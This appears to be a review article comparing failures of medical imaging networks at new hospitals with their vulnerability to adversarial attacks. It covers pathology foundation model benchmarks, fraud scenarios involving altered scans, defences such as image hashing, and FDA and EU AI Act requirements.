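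Some features that fail at new hospitals, such as the metal token in Zech's X-rays, are highly robust to attack. Adversarial training does not penalise a network for using the token. By making faint signs of disease less useful, it could even make the network rely on the token more.

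## Whether networks that generalise better also resist attack

Training a network to resist attack did not make it more accurate at new hospitals in any of the three studies that tried it. But a network that copes well with new hospitals could still be harder to attack, as we would expect if an attacked scan is just another unfamiliar scan. To test this, we need to know how networks fail at new hospitals without an attack, and whether those that fail least also resist attack best.

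### What networks lose at a new hospital

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies that tested a diagnostic network both on scans like its training scans (internal validation) and on scans from elsewhere (external validation). They screened 318 abstracts and rejected 211 for lacking external validation. Six studies of CT or MRI scans met all their criteria. The table shows the five that reported AUC, sensitivity (the share of diseased scans the network flags) or specificity (the share of healthy scans it clears). Each arrow runs from the internal result to the external one.

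| Task | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza, chest CT | 0.91 → 0.90 | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 0.95 → 0.91 | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| Multiple sclerosis, brain MRI | 0.95 → 0.933 | – | – |
| Nasopharynx MRI | 0.92 → 0.88 | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% |
| Neck fracture, CT | – | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

The loss of up to 24 points of specificity that the review highlights comes entirely from the neck fracture study. That study compared only 50 patients with a fracture to 50 without one, and Suleman and colleagues judged its patient selection to be at high risk of bias. With only 50 scans without a fracture, chance alone could move the specificity by about 13 points either way. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

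In two of the other studies, specificity rose at the new site while sensitivity fell. This can happen when a network gives scans from the new site slightly lower scores and the threshold stays the same. In that case, a hospital could recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold. Changing the threshold wouldn't work for the fracture network, whose sensitivity hardly changed, because a higher threshold would clear more healthy scans only by missing more fractures.

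The median loss of AUC was about 0.03. Suleman and colleagues also cite a larger review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC. Losses at new hospitals are common but usually modest, whereas Finlayson's attack reduced a network's AUC to zero. This difference doesn't show that the causes differ, because only the attack is designed to find the worst case.

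### How a network learns the hospital instead of the disease

One reason for these losses is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on features that predict the diagnosis in the training images but are not caused by the disease. For example, chest X-ray networks for COVID-19 tended to use scanner artefacts, text printed on the image and positioning markers instead of signs of pneumonia (*Noise Injection*, 2025).

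Such marks can reveal the hospital, as the metal tokens did in Zech's X-rays. If most of the COVID-19 X-rays in a training set come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, the lettering style separates the two groups almost perfectly. The network then does well on held-out X-rays but not at a third hospital, where X-rays of sick and healthy patients have the same lettering.

Networks can also use patients' characteristics as shortcuts. Suleman and colleagues describe a study in which networks could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and the networks that relied more on demographic cues did worse in new settings.

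Printed lettering, like a metal token, is too conspicuous for a small attack to erase. Cropping it out of the training images might therefore improve accuracy at new hospitals without making the network harder to attack. Differences in scanner noise or tissue staining can be much fainter, so a network that relies on them might both lose accuracy at new hospitals and be vulnerable to attacks. The best evidence on this comes from pathology.

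### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Many pathology systems now use a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images, usually unlabelled, and then adapted to many tasks. The model turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features. A simple classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from those features.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether the features also reveal where a slide came from. They took 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, and ran them through ten foundation models. With the features of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time and the type of cancer only 83.0% of the time.

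They also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar features, and calculated a ratio:

R = (neighbours with the same type of cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A model that organises tissue mainly by disease scores above 1. Only Virchow2 did, with a score of 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

These signatures also contributed to mistakes. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours, and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. They limited this analysis to two cancers with slides from all five centres, so by chance about 20% of the misleading neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. Those neighbours showed a different cancer, so they can't have been other patches from the same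 slide.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work into PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centres. Its robustness index concerns differences between hospitals, not attacks. The index compares how often a patch's neighbours have the same tissue type but come from a different hospital with how often they come from the same hospital but have a different tissue type. A score near 1 means the first kind of neighbour is far more common. Scores for 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

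Kömen and colleagues found that models with a low index also tended to generalise less well. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, describes one model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

Models can have high held-out accuracy and still be strongly influenced by which hospital an image came from. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) used lymph-node images from the CAMELYON collections to test whether each patch lay closer to the same kind of tissue from other hospitals or to different tissue from its own hospital. Four of their models told tumour from normal tissue about 97% of the time. But the hospital had at least as much influence as the tissue for 22.5% of patches with CONCH,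 17.4% with CONCHv1.5, 73.7% with Hibou-B and 99.3% with Hibou-L.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compares seven models on real slides of 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. The foundation models beat conventional convolutional networks on both internal and external slides, but even the best lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few externally stained slides to the classifier's training set recovered much of the loss.

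### Foundation models against older networks

Pathology models differ greatly in how well they generalise to new hospitals, so they are useful for testing whether generalisation is linked to robustness. Yajnik and colleagues measured something close to both properties in twelve pathology foundation models and two ResNets. They froze each model's weights and trained a single-layer classifier on its features to detect cancer in four datasets.

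To measure robustness, they applied eleven kinds of perturbation, including noise, staining changes, blur and rotation. The paper calls these clinically realistic, but the researchers did not choose their settings at random. For each image, they searched for the most harmful ones:

max L( h(T(x, φ)), y ), with φ within a set limit

Here T alters the image and φ stands for the settings, such as the angle of rotation or the amount of blur. The formula is the same as the attacker's but with a different set of permitted changes, so the test falls between a corruption test and an attack.

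The score for each perturbation was the AUC averaged over a range of limits. It was about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom, 0.6 to 0.75 for changes in stain and colour, and 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression. An average below 0.5 means the search had started to reverse the ranking of images, as Finlayson's attack did. Noise probably does so much harm partly because the search can set every pixel separately, whereas for rotation it can choose only the angle.

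To measure generalisation, Yajnik and colleagues grouped the images in each dataset into clusters with similar features, trained the classifier on four-fifths of the clusters and tested it on the rest. Compared with the usual training and test sets, this lowered the AUC by an average of 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another, PanNuke. Part of the PanNuke drop is misleading, because its usual sets share patients and slides, which inflates the score they give. The clusters come from within each dataset, so the method tests performance on dissimilar tissue rather than on images from a new hospital.

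The foundation models did better than the ResNets on both tests. Virchow2 and UNI2 were among the best on each. On dissimilar tissue, AUC fell by about 0.07 for the leading models and by up to 0.36 for some of the older or smaller ones. We would expect this if generalisation and robustness had the same cause, but a third factor could have improved both. If the ResNets had learned their features from everyday photographs, as is usual, the foundation models' main advantage may have been their earlier training on tissue images.

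Robustness to the perturbations improved with network size only up to roughly 300 to 600 million weights, and performance on dissimilar tissue levelled off at around 600 million.

The link is also weaker among the foundation models. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the most robust to Yajnik's perturbations but among the worst in the studies of hospital signatures. EXAONEPath was also among the most robust to Yajnik's perturbations, but de Jong's classifier could identify the medical centre from EXAONEPath's features 98.7% of the time.

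### One pattern that disrupts many models

Good performance across many tissue datasets does not protect pathology foundation models from a deliberate attack. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one such model, UNI2-h, to create a single faint noise pattern. They added this pattern to every test image, whatever tissue it showed, and then gave the altered images to other models without adjusting the pattern.

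| Model | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Colorectal tissue | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Colorectal tissue | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Colorectal tissue | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| KimiaNet | Lung and colon tissue | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| CSCO | Lung and colon tissue | 83.1% | 20.0% |

On the nine-class colorectal task, UNI2-h did little better than guessing, which would be right about 11% of the time. KimiaNet and CSCO are convolutional networks, so the effect isn't limited to transformers. On a separate collection of tumour images not used to create the pattern, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 points, depending on the model.

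The damage was smaller in systems that combine images with text. The accuracy of CONCH, which learns from both, fell from 95.6% to 78.9%. For SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides, the researchers made a new pattern using the assistant's own image model. SlideChat's overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, and its accuracy at predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

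The perturbation budget was 20, presumably out of 255 grey levels, far larger than the one grey level that fooled Ma's networks. A fixed pattern has to be stronger because it can't exploit the details of a particular image. When Wang and colleagues fitted a separate pattern to each image, the accuracy of UNI2-h fell to 0% on those images, but it was still 95.0% when the same patterns were applied to new images. They describe the universal pattern as visually imperceptible, though pathologists would need to confirm that for a budget this large.

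These results are strong evidence that a model can classify new tissue images very well and still fail under attack. They are less useful for ranking the models, because the success of a transferred attack also depends on how closely the target resembles the model used to create the attack, as Bortsova found. Prov-GigaPath kept nearly twice as much accuracy as Virchow2, even though Virchow2 is much less affected by hospital signatures. This looks like evidence against a link between generalisation and robustness, but Virchow2 may resemble UNI2-h more closely than Prov-GigaPath does.

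### Corruption and attack in small networks

White-box attacks are computed on the target network itself, so their success doesn't depend on how closely it resembles a surrogate. When Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero used such attacks on ZACH-ViT and three other small networks, the networks' average ranking across seven datasets was the same on clean and corrupted images but changed under PGD.

The contrast is clearer in the scores for individual datasets. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings of the networks agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It averages 0.88 between clean and corrupted images, and the order is identical on five of the seven datasets. Between clean images and PGD, it averages only 0.12, and the order is exactly reversed on the abdominal organ images.

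Each dataset's correlation is very rough because it is based on only four networks, and many scores under PGD were so close to zero that their order could be luck. The contrast still supports Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero's view that resisting attacks is a distinct problem, which a design suited to the images does not solve. However, these results are for held-out and corrupted images, and the networks might rank differently at another hospital.

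Accuracy on clean images doesn't always predict performance on corrupted ones either. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five models that answer questions about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on corrupted ones. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1 points.

### Reducing hospital signatures and measuring the effect on attacks

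Comparing finished models is a weaker test than making one model less sensitive to differences between hospitals and checking whether it also becomes harder to attack. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did something similar by training on X-rays with altered contrast. This helped with contrast shifts but protected against attacks much less than adversarial training did.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned ten pathology models to make their features depend less on the scanner and the staining, and measured each model's PathoROB index and resistance to attack. They tested resistance with the benchmark from *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025), which runs PGD on 12 tissue datasets and records how many points of performance each model loses. In the table, each arrow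 runs from the value before fine-tuning to the value after it.

| Model | PathoROB index | Points lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 41.9 → 38.8 |
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 32.2 → 24.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 40.6 → 28.6 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 31.0 → 24.1 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 35.7 → 23.2 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 → 0.875 | 32.0 → 29.3 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 42.1 → 32.4 |
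| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 33.7 → 27.6 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 31.1 → 7.7 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 32.7 → 26.2 |

After the extra training, all ten models were less sensitive to which hospital an image came from, and all ten lost fewer points under attack. The average loss fell from 35.3 points to 26.2. If the training had no effect on attacks, the chance of all ten improving would be about 1 in 1,000. The average score on clean images barely changed (83.2 before and 83.3 after), so the smaller loss wasn't due to a lower starting score. This is the best evidence in medical imaging that reducing a model's dependence on the hospital can also make it harder to attack.

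However, the two improvements were not proportional. Phikon-v2 gained the most in its index but lost only 3.1 points less under attack, while Virchow2 had one of the smallest gains in its index and lost 23.4 points less. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two improvements is only 0.15. If a single fault caused both problems, the improvements should have matched much more closely. The extra training may instead have made the features steadier in general, which helped with each problem separately.

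The Virchow2 result also needs checking with a stronger attack. Filiot and colleagues ran the benchmark with reduced numerical precision, which can hide very small gradients from PGD. There is no evidence that this happened, but a drop from 31.1 points to 7.7 is very different from the other models' results.

### The correlation nobody has measured

The same table provides a rough test of whether models that generalise better are also more robust. Before the extra training, the rank correlation between a model's PathoROB index and the points it lost under attack was −0.22. We would expect a negative correlation if the two failures were related, but this one is weak. With ten models, it would have to be stronger than about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant.

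The choice of metric matters here too, because counting points lost makes a model with a low clean score look more robust than it is. If the attack scores and clean scores use the same units, subtracting the attack score from the clean score gives each model's remaining performance under attack. The rank correlation between remaining performance and the PathoROB index is 0.55, which is much stronger but still not significant.

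The index is also an imperfect measure of generalisation because it describes a model's features rather than its accuracy at a new hospital. Grisi and colleagues also found that the index used only 10% to 46% of the lymph-node image patches, with a different subset for each model. When their own measure replaces the index, the correlation with points lost is −0.33 for the nine models that both studies tested.

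No study seems to have reported the correlation between external accuracy and robust accuracy across a large set of medical image classifiers. Ghaffari Laleh and Alhamoud each measured both on the same networks, but compared only a few. This gap exists partly because external validation is rare. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite an analysis of 516 studies of medical imaging AI, fewer than 6% of which included external validation.

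Research on everyday photographs has compared more networks than research on medical images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* compared 18 ImageNet networks, but it used held-out accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether networks that generalise better also resist attack.

A medical version would need more networks than any of these pathology studies attacked. With ten networks, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.8 or higher. To detect a correlation of 0.5 equally reliably, it would need about 29 networks.

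## What the two failures mean for testing and deployment

A network can fail at a new hospital because the scanner or mix of patients is different, and the problem can affect every scan the hospital takes. An adversarial example requires someone who gains from a wrong answer, can alter the scan before the network reads it, and knows enough about the network to compute the change. Hospitals therefore need to consider how likely such an attacker is, as well as how easily the network fails.

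### Motives for altering a scan

Finlayson and colleagues, who reduced a pneumothorax network's accuracy to 0%, argue that the motive for such attacks would be mostly financial. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cite one study's estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals already "upcode", choosing the diagnosis codes that pay the most. Insurers respond by demanding proof, and the researchers predict that insurers will eventually want an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before they pay.

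In one scenario, an insurer pays for skin surgery only if a network classifies the patient as needing it. A dishonest dermatologist could add a perturbation to each photograph so that the network always gives that result. As evidence that the motive exists, the paper cites a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

Another scenario involves cancer drug trials, which often use the amount of tumour visible on chest CT as a secondary measure of whether the drug works. If regulators required a network to make that measurement, the company running the trial could alter the scans to get a positive result. The reward could be large, since by one estimate the median revenue from a cancer drug is as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval.

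An insurer could also cheat. If it had to pay for eye surgery whenever a network confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could alter the mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified. Patients would then miss surgery they need, whereas the dermatologist's attack would lead to unnecessary surgery. In all three scenarios, the attacker handles the images as part of their normal work, so they don't need to break in.

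### Easier ways to cheat

A fraudster could submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma instead of perturbing the patient's own image. Finlayson and colleagues reply that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with every image it has already received. A slightly perturbed image would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient. This is a good reply only if the insurer runs such checks, because otherwise swapping the image is easier than perturbing it.

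The fraudster could also add signs of disease to the patient's own scan. Bortsova and colleagues considered this less likely in 2020, because realistic edits were hard to control and could require large training sets. That argument is weaker now that generative models can redraw an X-ray in another scanner's style, as in Stammel's study. An edited scan might also fool a radiologist, which a small perturbation is not designed to do.

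Someone with access to the hospital's records could change the diagnosis or the bill directly. The advantage of altering the image with an adversarial attack is that the wrong answer comes from a trusted system. An auditor who ran the same network on the stored image would get the same result. A different network might expose the fraud, since attacks don't always transfer.

The other main objection is that clinicians review the results. A radiologist who sees an obvious pneumothorax will not accept a network's classification of the scan as healthy. Finlayson and colleagues reply that an attacker would choose borderline scans, on which specialists often disagree. They also point out that some systems have no reviewer. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its first approval of a computer vision system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

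These objections are fairly convincing for a hospital where radiologists read every scan and the network only assists them, but much less so for an insurer that lets a network approve or refuse payments automatically.

### Access to images and networks

Finlayson's scenarios are all hypothetical, and little public information exists about real attacks on radiology departments. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), says in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that there are no published data on successful attacks against these departments specifically. Chen also says that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to check without data. Hospitals therefore have no reliable tampering rate to plan around. A lack of reported cases would not be very reassuring, because staff could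 easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary network error.

Most of the attacks that hospitals report have other aims. Healthcare in Europe cites an estimate that ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, caused 71% of the cybersecurity incidents that disrupted patient care in the European Union. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025. These crimes require no knowledge of a neural network, though a similar break-in could let someone alter scans.

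Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. The figure counts images that anyone could view without hacking tools, so it doesn't show how many scans an attacker could alter before a network reads them. But exposed images could help an attacker train a surrogate network, and attacks transferred better in Bortsova's experiments when the surrogate was trained on the same images as the target.

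They consider attacks without full access to the network the most realistic kind. They advise developers to make these attacks harder by not relying only on public datasets and standard pretrained networks, and by not disclosing design details. But secrecy also makes it harder for independent researchers to test a network. Finlayson and colleagues expect most designs to become public anyway, because doctors and regulators value published evidence.

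The main recent guidance for US radiology departments is Chen, Desjardins and colleagues' *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), a white paper from the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM. It replaces guidance from 2019 and recommends several layers of access control, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. At SIIM's 2026 meeting, four of the paper's authors said that data are at risk at almost every stage, from the order for a scan to the scanner, the image archive, the workstation and the final report. They also warned about stolen passwords and said staff should check USB drives and image discs carefully before loading them into hospital systems.

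Such precautions make it harder for an outsider to alter a scan. They do little about a dermatologist who has permission to submit photographs.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest a defence that would also work against some insiders. As soon as the scanner captured an image, it would store a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing even one pixel would almost certainly change the hash. Before the network read the image, the hospital or insurer would recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. This would reveal a perturbation, an edited tumour or a swapped file, and the network would not need to change. However, routine processing also alters pixels, so the comparison would have to use the original image.

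A hash can't detect a change made before the scanner or camera records the image. The researchers tested this kind of attack with a conspicuous patch that covered part of the image. The patch reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to 0% when they designed it using the target network, and to 9.7% when they used another network. Patches made from real X-rays left accuracy at 92.1%, so covering part of the image was not the main cause of the drop. The researchers suggest that an ophthalmologist could fix an adversarial patch to a camera lens and make every patient appear to have the disease. This would work only if nobody looked at the images, because the patch is easy to see.

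### Which test reveals which failure

| Failure | Test | Remedy | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy at a new hospital | External validation, then a trial on local scans | New threshold; training on scans from more hospitals | Hospitals outside the sample; attacks |
| Decline after installation | Regular comparison with confirmed diagnoses | New threshold; retraining | Rare diseases; errors that nobody corrects |
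| Errors on noisy or blurred scans | Corruption tests | Image-quality checks; training on corrupted scans | Real scanner changes unlike the simulated ones |
| Attack with the network's weights | Several white-box attacks, plus one that ignores gradients | Adversarial training; tighter control of the weights | Stronger attacks; patches and edited anatomy |
| Attack without the weights | Transfer attacks from several surrogates | Private training data; limits on repeated queries | Surrogates that resemble the target more closely |
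| Swapped or altered image file | Comparison with a hash from the scanner | Access controls; rejection of files that don't match | Changes before the scanner stores the hash |

A hospital that expects attacks should test those attacks on its own scans. Alhamoud's adversarially trained networks were much less robust at a new hospital than at familiar ones, so a developer's own robustness figure could be far too high.

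Local trials also need enough scans. If a network's true accuracy at a hospital is 85%, a trial with 100 scans will usually give a result within about seven points of that, which is too imprecise to detect a five-point drop reliably. With 500 scans, the margin is about three points. Hospitals need to keep checking the network after installation, because scanners and patients change. According to The ICE Community, the ACR approved a practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026 and has a registry, Assess-AI, that helps practices monitor their systems.

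### An example with 10,000 scans a year

In a hypothetical example, a network is 90% accurate at the hospital that developed it but only 85% accurate at a second hospital, which reads 10,000 scans a year. The second hospital would have expected 1,000 errors a year, and the five-point drop adds another 500.

Now suppose someone tampers with some of the scans and the attack always works. Tampering adds an error only if the network would otherwise have been right, as it is for 85% of scans.

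| Scans tampered with | Extra errors from tampering | Extra errors from the external drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 500 |
| 10 | about 9 | 500 |
| 100 | 85 | 500 |
| 588 | 500 | 500 |

Someone would have to tamper with about one scan in 17 to do as much damage as the five-point drop.

Radiologists may catch more of the ordinary errors than of those caused by tampering. If they catch 80% of the errors from the drop in accuracy on external data, 100 remain. If an attacker chooses borderline scans, radiologists might catch only half of the errors from tampering. The attacker would then have to alter about 235 scans to leave 100 errors, which is still one scan in 43.

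Adversarial training could increase the total number of errors at this hospital. Suppose it lowers accuracy on unaltered scans from 85% to 83% but raises accuracy on attacked scans from 0% to 65%, roughly in line with Alhamoud's results. With ten attacked scans a year, the ordinary network would make about 1,509 errors and the robust one about 1,702. The robust network would make fewer errors only if someone attacked more than about 3% of scans.

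A detector would also be less useful if tampering were rare, because most of its alarms could be false. Suppose ten scans in 10,000 had been attacked, and the detector caught all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Staff would have to investigate about 110 alarms to find the ten real ones.

Tampering can harm a small group of patients without changing the overall figures much. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 skin photographs a year, and one clinic alters 200 photographs of harmless lesions, or 2% of the total. If the network would have classified 85% of those lesions as harmless from the unaltered photographs, 170 people could have unnecessary surgery. For that insurer, checking where images come from may be more useful than a small gain in average accuracy.

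### Attacks as a stress test

Adversarial attacks could still be useful for testing where no attacker is expected. Paschali and colleagues, who compared three skin-lesion networks, proposed using adversarial examples to test how medical networks handle extreme inputs, alongside the usual test on unseen images.

Attacks are easier to run than external validation because they can reuse the original test set, whereas external validation requires scans and reliable diagnoses from another hospital. Dong and colleagues needed only about 12 minutes of computing time to run AutoAttack on their retinal network. Attacks can also reveal differences between networks that perform similarly on held-out images, as they did with Rodriguez's chest X-ray networks.

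Balli and colleagues used attacks in this way in June 2026, to find weaknesses in a network rather than to defend it from criminals. The network judges whether a small, faint object is visible in a CT image of a plastic test object, which helps hospitals choose a lower-radiation scanner setting. A single-step attack changed up to 75% of its visibility ratings at intermediate budgets. A slower attack that searches for the smallest harmful change succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training reduced the slower attack's success rate to 7% without harming the network's ordinary performance.

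The study also compared image texture before and after the attacks. Most overall image statistics barely changed, but some texture measurements shifted consistently when an attack succeeded. These shifts give developers something specific to investigate, which a lower accuracy score alone would not. All the images came from one scanner, though, so the study can't show whether the more robust network would also work better on another machine.

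The argument against using attacks to choose a network is that they may rank networks by a weakness that never affects patients. Ghaffari Laleh's two pathology networks differed mainly under attack, so choosing the more robust one would hardly have helped patients at the outside hospitals unless someone attacked their slides. In Han's study, a developer who used only attack results to choose between the ordinary network and the one with standard adversarial training would have picked the worse one for the other hospital's patients.

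The disagreement is about which input changes a network should be able to handle. Balli and colleagues cite a definition under which a network is robust if its performance stays above a tolerated level for a specified range of input changes. If that range covers new scanners, noise and different patients, a worst-case change to every pixel may not belong in it. Testing against worst-case changes would still be useful if robustness to attack predicted performance on changes within the range, but nobody has established that it does for medical images.

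Suppose a developer trains ten networks whose accuracy at a new hospital has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If robustness and accuracy there have a correlation of 0.3, choosing the most robust network would improve that accuracy by roughly half a point on average. If the correlation is zero, the expected gain is zero, and if it is negative, the choice would lower accuracy on average.

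Redrawn X-rays like those in Stammel's study may also provide a better easy-to-run test than attacks. Results on those images predicted the effect of a real scanner change very well. This finding comes from one task and one kind of shift, but hospitals do have to deal with scanner changes. Where no attacker is likely, attacks seem more useful for finding out what a network relies on than for choosing which network to install.

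### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's main document on this subject is still a draft. Its 67 pages of recommendations cover a device's whole life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In October 2026, the agency made finalising this guidance one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

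The draft guidance encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor devices for drift after release, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Validating across representative populations is close to external validation but not the same, because a developer could test on a varied group of patients who all attended the hospitals that supplied the training scans. The draft also lists "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to mislead a model, among the cybersecurity risks for AI devices.

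Even final FDA guidance would not be binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". They contain the agency's current recommendations, so a developer may take another approach.

A related FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It concerns plans that set out in advance how a developer will modify an AI device and assess each change. Such a plan could include retraining a network when its accuracy falls at new hospitals.

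Cybersecurity has a firmer legal basis. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must have a plan to address vulnerabilities, list the software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The section does not mention adversarial examples or set a minimum robust accuracy. A manufacturer could satisfy much of it with secure software and prompt updates while the imaging model remained vulnerable to adversarial attack.

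### What the EU AI Act will require

European law is more explicit about attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which can include AI in medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

Article 15 deals with the two failures in separate paragraphs. Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A change of scanner could plausibly count as such an inconsistency, but the article does not mention external validation. Article 15(5) requires resilience to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that technical measures must address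 "where appropriate".

The reference to unauthorised third parties fits medicine poorly, because most of the attackers Finlayson describes are allowed to handle the images. The sentence on adversarial examples does not repeat that condition, so it could be read as covering authorised people too. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and call for closer agreement between the legal terms and those used in machine learning.

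None of this applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which might affect some public hospitals.

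Developers also lack an official test. If they met a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU recognises, they would be legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development. Until they are published, two developers could use very different attack budgets and both describe their networks as appropriately robust.

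The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of EU medical device law, which Trevino discusses in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies whose members have a commercial interest in testing requirements, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. This could remove the Act's explicit reference to adversarial examples from the rules they must meet.
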